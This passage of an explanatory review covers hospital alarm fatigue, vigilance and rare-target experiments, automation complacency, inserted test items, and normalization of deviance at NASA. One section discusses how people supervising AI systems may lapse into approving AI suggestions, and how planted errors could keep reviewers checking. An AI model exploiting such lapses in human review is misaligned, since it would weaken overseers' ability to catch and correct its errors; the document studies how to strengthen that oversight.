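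The nurses also received little information about each alarm. Most alarms sent a text to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong. A nurse who knows that 99 percent of such messages on the ward need no action has to guess which ones do.

### Whether slow responses are mistakes

A larger video study at the same hospital suggests that nurses guess fairly well which alarms need action. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017) found that fewer than 1 percent of alarms were actionable. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the team filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

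But HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses answered those 50 alarms in about a minute on average. No delay endangered a patient. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had done "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". If he is right, much of what looks like alarm fatigue in the average response time is nurses sensibly choosing which alarms to answer quickly. Running to all 11,745 alarms would have taken them away from other patients 11,695 times for no benefit.

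Fifty actionable alarms are too few to detect rare mistakes. Even if none of them involved a harmful delay, the true rate of harmful delays could be as high as 6 percent, which would be a serious problem in a hospital with thousands of actionable alarms a year. Nurses also rely on cues to choose which alarms to answer, and a deteriorating patient does not always provide any. A nurse may know that a child is fragile, but when an apparently stable child has an unexpected emergency, experience would suggest ignoring the alarm.

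Working conditions also accounted for some of the delay. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15 percent for each hour of the shift, which would make them about three times as long after eight hours if the increase compounds. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded fastest when they had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, or had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. The slower responses of experienced nurses fit the researchers' suggestion that years of unnecessary alarms may affect response times more than those in the last two hours. But experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait, or may be assigned different patients.

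In Philadelphia, nurses took about twice as long to respond to alarms when parents were in the room, presumably because someone was already watching the child. But *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a newborn unit where many nurses said they responded faster when parents were there. Nurses in that unit were already in the room for 35 percent of critical alarms, and their own care had probably set off many of these. A study that counts those alarms as exposure may be measuring how much care a patient needs.

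### Surveys of nurses

Surveys cost less than video, and researchers have done many more of them. For *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues surveyed 70 nurses in five units of a Munich university hospital in early 2024. The nurses averaged 17.7 out of 36 on a nine-statement questionnaire, which the researchers call moderate to high alarm fatigue.

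Nurses who worked more than eight days a month scored 18.1, and those who worked less scored 16.1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), but this is poor evidence that the number of working days doesn't matter, because it compares 49 nurses with only 9. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points lower to 6 points higher for those who worked more, and a 6-point effect would be large on this scale. The comparison by experience had the same weakness, with 52 nurses against 6.

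The score also combines five statements about the nurse, such as whether alarms reduce concentration, with four about the ward, such as whether staff regularly adjust alarm limits. A nurse on a badly organized ward could therefore get a high score while answering every alarm promptly. Answers to the four ward statements were also only weakly related to each other, with an internal consistency of 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

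*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles published between 2015 and 2025. Nurses reported headaches, exhaustion and stress, and in one source 93 percent said that alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms. The review accepted studies regardless of quality. Some studies linked alarm fatigue to burnout, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether alarms wear nurses out or exhausted nurses find alarms harder to bear, and more surveys of the same kind would not solve this problem.

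Surveys may also miss the staff whose answers matter most. For *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, researchers in São Paulo invited 200 nursing staff in 2024, and 92 took part. The most overworked may have had no time to answer, or those most annoyed by alarms may have been the most eager to respond. A more basic limit is that people can't report an alarm they did not notice. Nurses are the best source on whether alarms distress them, and that distress is a good enough reason to reduce the noise. Finding out whether they miss alarms requires observing what they do.

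### Deaths attributed to alarms

The best-known figure for harm is the 566 alarm-related deaths reported over five and a half years in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports. That is about 103 deaths a year. The Joint Commission's count of 80 deaths over three and a half years is about 23 a year.

The difference probably reflects who reports to each body more than how many people died. Manufacturers and hospitals are legally required to report certain device-related deaths to the FDA, and anyone else may report them. But someone must first suspect that a device was involved. If a patient dies after a monitor fails to detect a lethal rhythm, staff may attribute the death to the illness and report nothing. On the other hand, a hospital and a manufacturer can both report the same death.

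Even complete reports would not provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many patients were on monitors or how many alarms sounded over the same period. Hospitals are also much more likely to report a death than a near miss, so the 80 deaths among the Joint Commission's 98 reports do not show that four out of five alarm failures are fatal.

The reports are just as weak on causes. "Alarm-related" can mean that the device was broken, that somebody had switched the alarm off, or that it sounded and nobody came. It can also include patients who would have died anyway. Monitored patients who are dying usually set off alarms, so an alarm before a death is weak evidence of what caused it. In San Francisco, five of the six patients with the longest episodes of ventricular tachycardia died after true alarms, three of them with orders not to resuscitate. To establish that an alarm failure caused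 a death, investigators need to know when the alarm sounded, who could hear it, and whether an earlier response would have saved the patient.

Even investigators sometimes assume that alarm fatigue was the cause. After a patient died in 2010, nurses did not recall hearing low heart-rate alarms, and federal officials took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, according to Drew and colleagues. But the alarms may have been too quiet, or the nurses may have been out of earshot. The death reports show that alarms can fail with fatal results and suggest where hospitals should look, but they can't establish that alarm fatigue caused the 566 reported deaths.

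### Attempts to reduce alarms

The safest way in principle for hospitals to reduce alarms is to improve the signal, because this removes false alarms without hiding true ones. Paine and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which disposable electrode wires produced 29 percent fewer alarms about lost or disconnected leads than reusable wires, but about as many alarms from noise. In another unit, alarms fell by 46 percent after staff began changing electrodes daily, but the researchers reported no statistical test.

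Better electrodes may be less effective at reducing false rhythm alarms. In San Francisco, the signal was poor in only 9 percent of these alarms. Most occurred because the software misread a good signal, a problem only the manufacturer can fix.

Hospitals can also widen the limits or add a delay, so that mild or brief changes do not sound an alarm. One cardiac unit had 89 percent fewer audible alarms after it changed its limits and reclassified its alarms. A children's ward went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40 after it introduced several measures, including limits set for each patient, daily electrode changes and stopping monitoring sooner. Because the ward combined these measures, no one can tell how much each one contributed.

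Software can help staff set alarm limits for each patient. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) recorded fewer alarms after installing such a program in a 56-bed unit (*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*). But they had no comparison unit, and the team included staff of Philips, which makes the monitors.

A trial in Philadelphia tested whether doctors and nurses could do the same in their daily safety meetings. The researchers paired eight children's units and tossed a coin to choose which unit in each pair would take part. On weekdays, they gave the charge nurse a sheet listing up to four patients with the most high-priority alarms in the previous four hours. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports that staff held 580 discussions about these patients, agreed on a change in 62 percent of them, and made 96 percent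 of the agreed changes.

Children whom staff discussed in the meetings had 135 fewer alarms in the next 24 hours. Part of this drop would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked patients when they were having many alarms, and similar children whom nobody discussed also had 38 fewer. The meetings therefore account for about 97 of the 135. Yet the units' total number of alarms did not fall. Staff discussed fewer than one child per unit per day, and the researchers calculate that this would cut a typical unit's alarms by about 5 percent. New patients with many alarms also kept arriving.

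### Whether fewer alarms improved care

Neither the Philadelphia trial nor the eight reduction studies in Paine and colleagues' review reported whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster. This is a large gap, since alarm fatigue is the main reason for cutting alarms. Nurses who have learned over ten years to discount alarms may need a long time to trust them again, even if most of the false ones disappear.

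The few studies that measured more than the number of alarms had modest results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed a response as effective if a nurse identified the alarm, interpreted it and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Effective responses rose from 38.9 percent before nurses received a manual to only 46.9 percent afterward, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the increase.

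*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac unit that changed many default alarm settings and gave nurses standard training. These steps were not enough to improve alarm fatigue, as assessed by a survey of nurses' attitudes.

The best patient outcomes in the review came from Dartmouth, whose ward monitors also had a low alarm limit and a delay. After Dartmouth introduced them, emergency rescues on the first ward fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. But these monitors gave continuous monitoring to patients who previously had none, so the results support adding well-adjusted monitors but can't show what happens when a hospital that already monitors everyone reduces its alarms.

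### The risk of missing real events

A 1997 trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, also in the review, randomly assigned patients recovering from surgery to an oxygen alarm that sounded below either 90 or 85 percent. The lower limit cut alarms by 61 percent, but 6 percent of those patients had a true oxygen shortage for more than a minute, compared with 2 percent of those with the higher limit. Some of the alarms between 85 and 90 percent had evidently prompted nurses to act before patients got worse. Using the same data, the researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms about as much, but would also have delayed warnings of sudden, severe drops.

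Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the patient and the nurses' other work. A minute of low oxygen is usually harmless in a recovery room with staff nearby. On a ward at night, where one nurse may have several patients, the same limit could be more dangerous because help takes longer to arrive, or safer because it spares the nurse many minor alarms. The trial measured the first effect but was not designed to measure the second.

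In the San Francisco data, true alarms for ventricular tachycardia would have fallen by 85 percent if the monitors had waited until an episode had lasted 10 seconds. A 30-second delay, which the treatment guideline might suggest, would have removed almost all of the brief episodes from the record. But the 12 remaining episodes were all cardiac arrests, and staff would have learned of each one half a minute late. Drew and colleagues therefore reject the 30-second delay.

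Reducing false alarms can also make a monitor miss a real cardiac arrest. Monitors could avoid many false reports of a stopped heart by counting smaller electrical signals as heartbeats. However, when the lower chambers stop, the upper ones may continue to produce small signals. A monitor that counts those as beats will show a heart rate for a patient whose heart is no longer pumping. For this reason, the US standard requires cardiac monitors to ignore signals below 0.15 millivolts. Manufacturers often set a higher threshold, such as 0.5 millivolts, and accept more false alarms. Drew and colleagues suggest lowering it to 0.15, preferably with a check that each beat matches a pulse in the oxygen or blood pressure reading. The check would help because the pulse depends on blood flow, which stops when the heart stops pumping.

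Disconnecting the monitor is the quickest way to eliminate a patient's alarms, and it was the most common change agreed in the Philadelphia meetings, at 32 percent. Staff often found that a child had needed monitoring on admission but had since recovered. The decision may be right, but it reduces coverage, and a hospital that judges its program by alarm counts will record it as a success even if the child gets worse unseen. To check for such harm, the researchers reviewed 26 calls to the emergency response team for children whom staff had discussed, and judged that none resulted from the changes. With no such event in 346 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 115.

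## Experiments on watching for rare events and relying on automation

A nurse whose patients set off many alarms may respond slowly because of the alarms, or because those patients also need more care. Hospital records can't easily separate these causes, but researchers in an experiment can change one and hold the other constant. They also decide when the dangerous events occur, so they know how many of those events people missed.

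### Time on watch

Research on sustained attention began in the Second World War. Well-trained and motivated British airmen, using radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "clock test", a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps, and volunteers spent two hours watching for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

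Watchers also give fewer false reports as time passes, which suggests that they are not simply becoming less alert. Psychologists distinguish a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell signals from other events) from their criterion (how sure they must be before reporting a signal). In many experiments, sensitivity held steady while people became more reluctant to report, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. A rest break might help someone whose sensitivity has dropped, but it would not change a belief that signals are unlikely.

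People also detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of all events. The evidence is mixed on whether performance declines over time when people watch complex displays. In one experiment, the performance of people watching three displays began to decline almost at once. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A supervisor who checked only whether performance got worse during a shift would not notice these misses.

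### Rare targets

In Mackworth's test, anyone who looked away could miss the signal and have no chance to look again. People examining an X-ray image can look for as long as they like, yet they still miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this effect.

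How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the targets from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize, so this is weaker evidence than the 2005 experiment. But it suggests that staff who often deal with emergencies could still miss an unusual one.

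Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they press the "nothing there" button too quickly out of habit. In some experiments, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of trials and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. Letting people correct their last answer would help those who pressed too quickly, but not those who never saw the target.

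### Automation that performs steadily

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had to find the signals themselves, staff with an automatic monitor have to notice when it misses one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulator on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

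The automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with variable automation. The researchers described this as the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance.

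The experiment compared automation of steady reliability with automation of varying reliability, so it does not show that people check less simply because a system is very reliable. Participants may have settled into a routine when reliability was steady, while changes in reliability may have reminded the others to keep checking. Participants with no other task detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. Complacency therefore depends partly on what else people have to do, and hospital staff nearly always have other tasks.

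### Answering alarms in proportion to their accuracy

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none.

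Matching usually leads to more wrong decisions than answering every alarm or none, whichever is right more often. Suppose a person can't tell a true alarm from a false one, and a share p of alarms is true. Answering every alarm is right with probability p, and ignoring every alarm is right with probability 1 − p. Matching, which means answering a random share p of alarms, is right with probability p² + (1 − p)².

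| Share of alarms that are true | Right if answering all | Right if ignoring all | Right if matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |

The table treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in a hospital. If ignoring a true alarm does harm M and answering a false one does harm F, a person should answer whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)F. When a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless trip, answering every alarm is worthwhile as long as more than about 1 percent are true. In San Francisco, about 1 in 320 alarms for ventricular tachycardia was for an episode long enough to treat. If the nurse had no other information, running to all of them would be worthwhile only if a missed episode were more than about 320 times as bad as a needless trip. A missed cardiac arrest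 may well be worse than that, but each trip also takes the nurse away from other patients, who may be having emergencies of their own.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range of accuracy. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while controlling quality in a simulated chemical plant. A red light meant that a container was probably faulty, and they had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. Between 10 and 90 percent of the red lights were correct, depending on the group. The students earned two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

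By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16 percent of alarms when 10 percent were true, and nearly all of them when 70 or 90 percent were true. The averages resembled probability matching, but individual students used different strategies. Of the 35 students in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least nine in ten alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms left more time for the arithmetic and, when most alarms were false, earned the most points.

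### Fatigue or a reasonable policy

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. One explanation is that repeated alarms fatigue people. Another is that people have correctly learned that most alarms are false and choose to spend their time on more useful things. If fatigue is the cause, people should respond less as needless alarms accumulate, even when the share of true alarms stays the same, and they may recover slowly after the alarms improve. If people are ignoring alarms by choice, they should respond more once they learn that the alarms have become more accurate, or once they can tell which ones are true.

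Manzey and colleagues' first experiment makes it unlikely that students ignored alarms because there were too many. Given the detection and false-alarm rates the researchers set, the group with the least accurate alarms would have received about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and the group with the most accurate about 73. The students with fewer alarms ignored far more of them. However, they also had about 38 false alarms per 100 containers, compared with about 7 in the other group, so fatigue from false alarms could still explain the difference. To rule that out, researchers would have to vary the number of alarms while keeping the share of true ones constant.

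The second experiment better supports the policy explanation. Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check the container's actual condition before deciding, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Students checked most alarms in every group except the one where 90 percent were true. Even when only 10 percent were true, nobody ignored nine in ten alarms, although many students had in the first experiment. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. In a fourth, workload from other tasks did affect the result, so being able to check alarms might help less on a busy ward.

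In the second experiment, the students with the least accurate alarms made the best decisions. Students judged 98 percent of alarms correctly when 10 percent were true, but only 87 percent when 90 percent were true, because in that group they often trusted the alarm without checking. The extra checking reduced how much arithmetic students completed. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 when they could not check.

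These results suggest that hospitals should make alarms easier to verify as well as less frequent. The Philadelphia nurses whose phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor" had to walk to the room to find out more. A message that included the heart trace would let them check in seconds. The experiments lasted less than about an hour, which is too short to show whether years of false alarms wear people down, and both explanations could be true of the same nurse.

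The experiment also measured how people respond when a monitor raises no alarm. When students couldn't check the system, all of them trusted the green light as long as at least 86 percent of green lights were correct. When they could check, they did so noticeably more often if 93 percent were correct than if 98 percent were. That is encouraging, but the students had practiced with feedback and had seen a table of the system's errors. Hospital staff rarely know how often a monitor is wrong when it raises no alarm, because finding out takes an independent check.

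### Air traffic controllers

In air traffic control, conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to examine 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47 percent were false. If controllers responded to alerts only as often as the alerts were true, they would ignore nearly half of the true ones.

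But facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, nor did aircraft there come too close more often. The alerts were a backup for controllers, who were already watching the same aircraft on radar and often changed an aircraft's course before an alert appeared. Controllers could therefore check an alert against what they already knew, much like the students in the second chemical-plant experiment.

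The study is evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but it compared only five facilities and did not assign false-alert rates at random. It also provides little evidence about systems whose alarms are almost always false. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African airspace where experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. Controllers there could reasonably treat the alerts as meaningless, and would then have to find every conflict without them.

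### Simulated emergencies in hospitals

Researchers can run a similar experiment in a working hospital by simulating an emergency. Between 2010 and 2012, a team at a large US emergency department marked empty treatment rooms as occupied and connected a device that imitated a patient's heart signal. For three minutes, the monitor showed either a dangerously slow heart or ventricular tachycardia. The staff did not know when a test would happen.

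Staff detected 1 of the first 20 simulated emergencies. The team found that two of the four computers running the system would not start, and that people sitting near the central screens sometimes muted alarms without reporting them. The department repaired the equipment, put large displays where nurses worked and adjusted the alarm settings. Staff then detected 11 of 20 emergencies, including 8 of the 10 cases of tachycardia but only 3 of the 10 cases of slow heart rate. Because the department made these changes together, it is unclear which helped most. Detection improved even though 124 of 127 tachycardia alarms from real patients during the last test period were false.

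These tests took place in empty rooms, with no patient to look ill or call for help, so they measured the alarm system with few of its usual backups. McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023) studied those backups in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*. They simulated critically low blood oxygen 59 times on wards and in intensive care at a children's hospital, then interviewed staff about what had helped them respond.

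A second notification to the nurse also protected patients, as did colleagues covering for one another, someone seeing a monitor from outside the room or at a central station, or someone already being at the bedside. A hospital that counted only how often the assigned nurse answered the first alarm would underestimate how well its patients were protected.

However, these backups can fail for the same reason. If the oxygen sensor gives a falsely normal reading, the second notification will not arrive and the central screen will look normal. Only a person at the bedside might notice a change in the child's color or breathing. Team coverage and bedside presence both depend on staffing, so they may weaken on the same night. Since the researchers set out to learn from successful responses, their list does not show how often each backup fails.

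Staff also need to be able to operate the monitor. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive care nurses to do 40 common tasks on the model of monitor they used at work. Only 2 of the tasks were completed correctly by all 30 nurses. Some failures were harmless, such as not finding the screen brightness setting, but others affected alarms directly. Only half of the nurses could change the lower alarm limit for average blood pressure, only half could deal with a false heart-rhythm alarm, and 19 could switch off the pacemaker setting.

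The nurses did much better on some similar tasks. For example, 29 of the 30 could change the limits for heart rhythms. This difference suggests that the monitors' menus were part of the problem, as well as the nurses' training. Of the 30 nurses, 25 had received no training on the monitors in the previous two months. A hospital that tells nurses to set limits for each patient should first check whether they can by watching a few of them try.

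### People who review AI output

People who supervise AI systems face several of these conditions at once. Real problems may be rare, the system may perform steadily for long periods, and reviewers often have other work. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who has to review an AI's explanations of cybersecurity alerts while tracking nearby ships. The paper cites an industry figure that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67 percent of them.

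Conklin and colleagues propose software that estimates how busy a submarine technician is from the submarine's depth, the number of nearby vessels and similar data. When the technician is busy, the software would hold back low-value alerts and let the AI handle more cases. They acknowledge that this could encourage people to approve whatever the AI suggests, so they would keep a record of every hidden case and regularly make the technician review a sample. The design assumes that these data predict how well people review. They call this assumption a hypothesis, and they have not tested the design with people.

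A test could follow the flight-simulator experiment. Researchers would plant known errors in the AI's explanations, vary the technician's other work, and count how many errors people caught with and without the new software. They would also need to count errors in the cases the software hid. Otherwise, the software could appear to improve review only because it left people fewer cases to get wrong.

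The sampled reviews are meant to keep reviewers alert, partly by making the automation's reliability seem to vary. But in the flight simulator, the varying automation actually performed worse for ten minutes at a time. Reviewers who sample only correct AI decisions might learn that checking is pointless. Planting errors would avoid this without making the AI less reliable.

### Inserting test items

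Airports already test their screeners with fake threats. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take further training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether inserted items also help people find real targets. They asked 102 students to look for a T among 11 L-shaped figures. In the ordinary condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. In the test condition, half of the students also received 50 extra displays scattered through the session, each with a T that the computer pointed out afterward. The other students received their 50 extra displays in one block, half of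 which contained a T.

Both groups found significantly more of the real targets when they had the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent. This is a better result than in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which tested seven remedies. Only bursts of common targets improved detection in that experiment, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Two other remedies, forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, did not eliminate the rare-target effect.

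The inserted items seem to work by making targets less rare. With the scattered displays, students saw a T in 25 percent of displays instead of 10 percent. A later experiment in the series suggested that this change in perceived frequency, not feedback alone, accounted for the benefit. If real bombs appear in one bag in a million and the system adds a false one to every fiftieth bag, screeners will see a threat in about 2 percent of bags, almost regardless of the real rate.

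But the benefit did not carry over well to other targets. When students searched for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the inserted items. Eye tracking showed that people looked more toward shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but did not inspect more of the display. An airport that inserted only guns could improve gun detection while doing little for explosives. A hospital that practiced only with loud cardiac alarms should not expect its staff to get better at noticing a pressure monitor that wrongly shows that a room is safe.

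*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Two readers cost more, but they examine real cases twice, including those with kinds of target that nobody thought to insert.

Test items also show how often people miss things, though the estimate for any one person is rough. If a screener misses 5 of 50 inserted images in a month, the measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. Pooling many screeners or months would give a better estimate. That estimate would still apply only to threats similar to the inserted ones, and it would be too low if screeners had learned to recognize the artificial images.

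### From students to trained staff

Most of the laboratory participants were students doing unfamiliar tasks for an hour or two. The "rare" targets in laboratory studies are also more common than those in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, whereas Becker's students saw a target in 10% of displays. Researchers use higher rates because showing one person 30 targets at a rate of 3 per 1,000 would take 10,000 images. If the miss rate keeps rising as targets get rarer, the students' results understate how often people miss targets in real work.

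Other differences make people perform worse in the laboratory than in a hospital. The students in the first chemical-plant experiment knew nothing about a container except the color of a light, while a nurse knows the patient's diagnosis and can often see the monitor from the corridor. The Philadelphia nurses answered the few alarms that needed action in about a minute, although they let thousands of others wait. Students also have less reason to be careful, because they lose only a few points for a mistake that could kill a patient in a hospital.

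Training does not remove every effect, since radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for airport screeners, though rarity is only one possible cause. But the air traffic controllers showed no sign of the cry-wolf effect that students readily show. Laboratory results are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size, and even the direction may change if trained staff have information that the students lacked.

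Experimenters also tell participants what to look for. Mackworth's volunteers knew that the pointer would sometimes jump, and the flight-simulator participants knew to watch for malfunctions. A nurse passing an isolation room usually has no warning that its pressure monitor might be wrong. The emergency department's unannounced tests came closer to that situation, and at first its staff missed 19 of 20.

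## How hospital staff come to accept departures from safety rules

People who work together for years can change what they regard as a problem. Even when a monitor detects a fault and staff notice the warning, they may treat it as an ordinary part of the job. The best-known explanation comes from a study of the US space program, and researchers have since applied it to hospitals.

### The Challenger launch decision

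The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA already knew these seals were weak. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that engineers had noted erosion of the primary O-rings on 14 of the previous 24 missions, including 9 of the last 10. Some of the backup rings had eroded too.

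Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by tracing how NASA came to launch shuttles despite known damage to their seals. In her account, engineers find an anomaly, such as erosion in a sealing ring that should not erode at all, study it, and explain why the seal still holds. Managers then expand what counts as normal to include that much damage. People treat the next shuttle's safe return as a reason to accept the same damage again. When worse damage appears, they compare it with the last damage they accepted rather than with the original design.

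Formal procedures did not prevent this. NASA had classed the O-rings as parts whose failure would probably cause deaths or the loss of the shuttle. That classification led to a launch constraint, which managers repeatedly waived. Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, suggested treating the O-ring problem as closed. After the accident, one manager said that because NASA expected erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

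The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers objected because the forecast was −1°C and they had too little data on how the seals worked below 12°C. Managers told them to provide evidence for their concern. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies, describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

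The earlier safe flights were weak evidence that erosion was safe. If erosion gave each flight a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there was still an 87 percent chance that all 14 flights with erosion would return safely. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, that chance was 99 percent, so the record is little help in telling the two risks apart. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 14 safe flights are compatible with a risk as high as 19 percent per flight.

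NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam punctured its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions. Months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". Sedlar and colleagues also cite research showing that anomaly reports declined over the missions before each disaster. The researchers thought NASA's staff had come to accept the anomalies, though a decline in reports could also mean that engineers had fixed some of them.

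### Pressure, past success and divided information

Production pressure makes the drawbacks of a safety check easier to see than its benefits. Everyone at NASA knew this launch had already been delayed several times, but they couldn't see whether a delay had prevented an accident. Each success also made further checks look less necessary.

Vaughan argued that information can stay scattered across a large organization without anyone hiding it, and called this "structural secrecy". Each team knows its own part of the work and passes only a summary upward. In a hospital, the nurses may know that a pressure panel has been beeping for weeks, the engineers may know that its sensor is old, and the admissions office may know that a patient with tuberculosis will arrive tonight. Nobody knows how urgent the repair is unless someone puts these facts together.

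Barkett and colleagues list one more mechanism, in which overseers grow too close to the organizations they oversee. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work that the FAA nominally supervised.

In knowing misconduct, by contrast, managers recognize a danger, weigh it against the consequences of delay and decide to take the risk. Vaughan concluded that the people who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe. Heavier penalties might deter people who knowingly risk lives, but would do little to change the minds of people who think what they are doing is safe.

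Writers on hospitals often use Vaughan's term more loosely. ASHRM's *Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare* (2021), a tip sheet on patient safety, quotes Vaughan's description of people "so much accustomed to a deviation that they don't consider it as deviant". But many hospital staff who take shortcuts know they are breaking a rule. They may think the rule is pointless, or they may see the danger but feel they have no time to follow it. Evidence that staff break rules does not by itself show that they have stopped seeing the danger.

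### Drift under cost and workload pressure

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained such departures by pressures of cost and workload rather than by what people believe. In his model, an organization works within three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers move away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move away from the second by saving effort. Both pressures push the work toward the third boundary, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it.

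Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) adapted this model to medicine in *Violations and migrations in health care*. They describe how deliberate departures from procedure first appear and how they may then stabilize, recede or progress to harm. Most departures have little effect on safety and help people get through their work, so managers often tolerate or even encourage them. Amalberti and colleagues consider them unavoidable but manageable. Depending on the phase, they recommend relaxing a rule, having colleagues check one another or restraining the few people whose conduct is dangerous.

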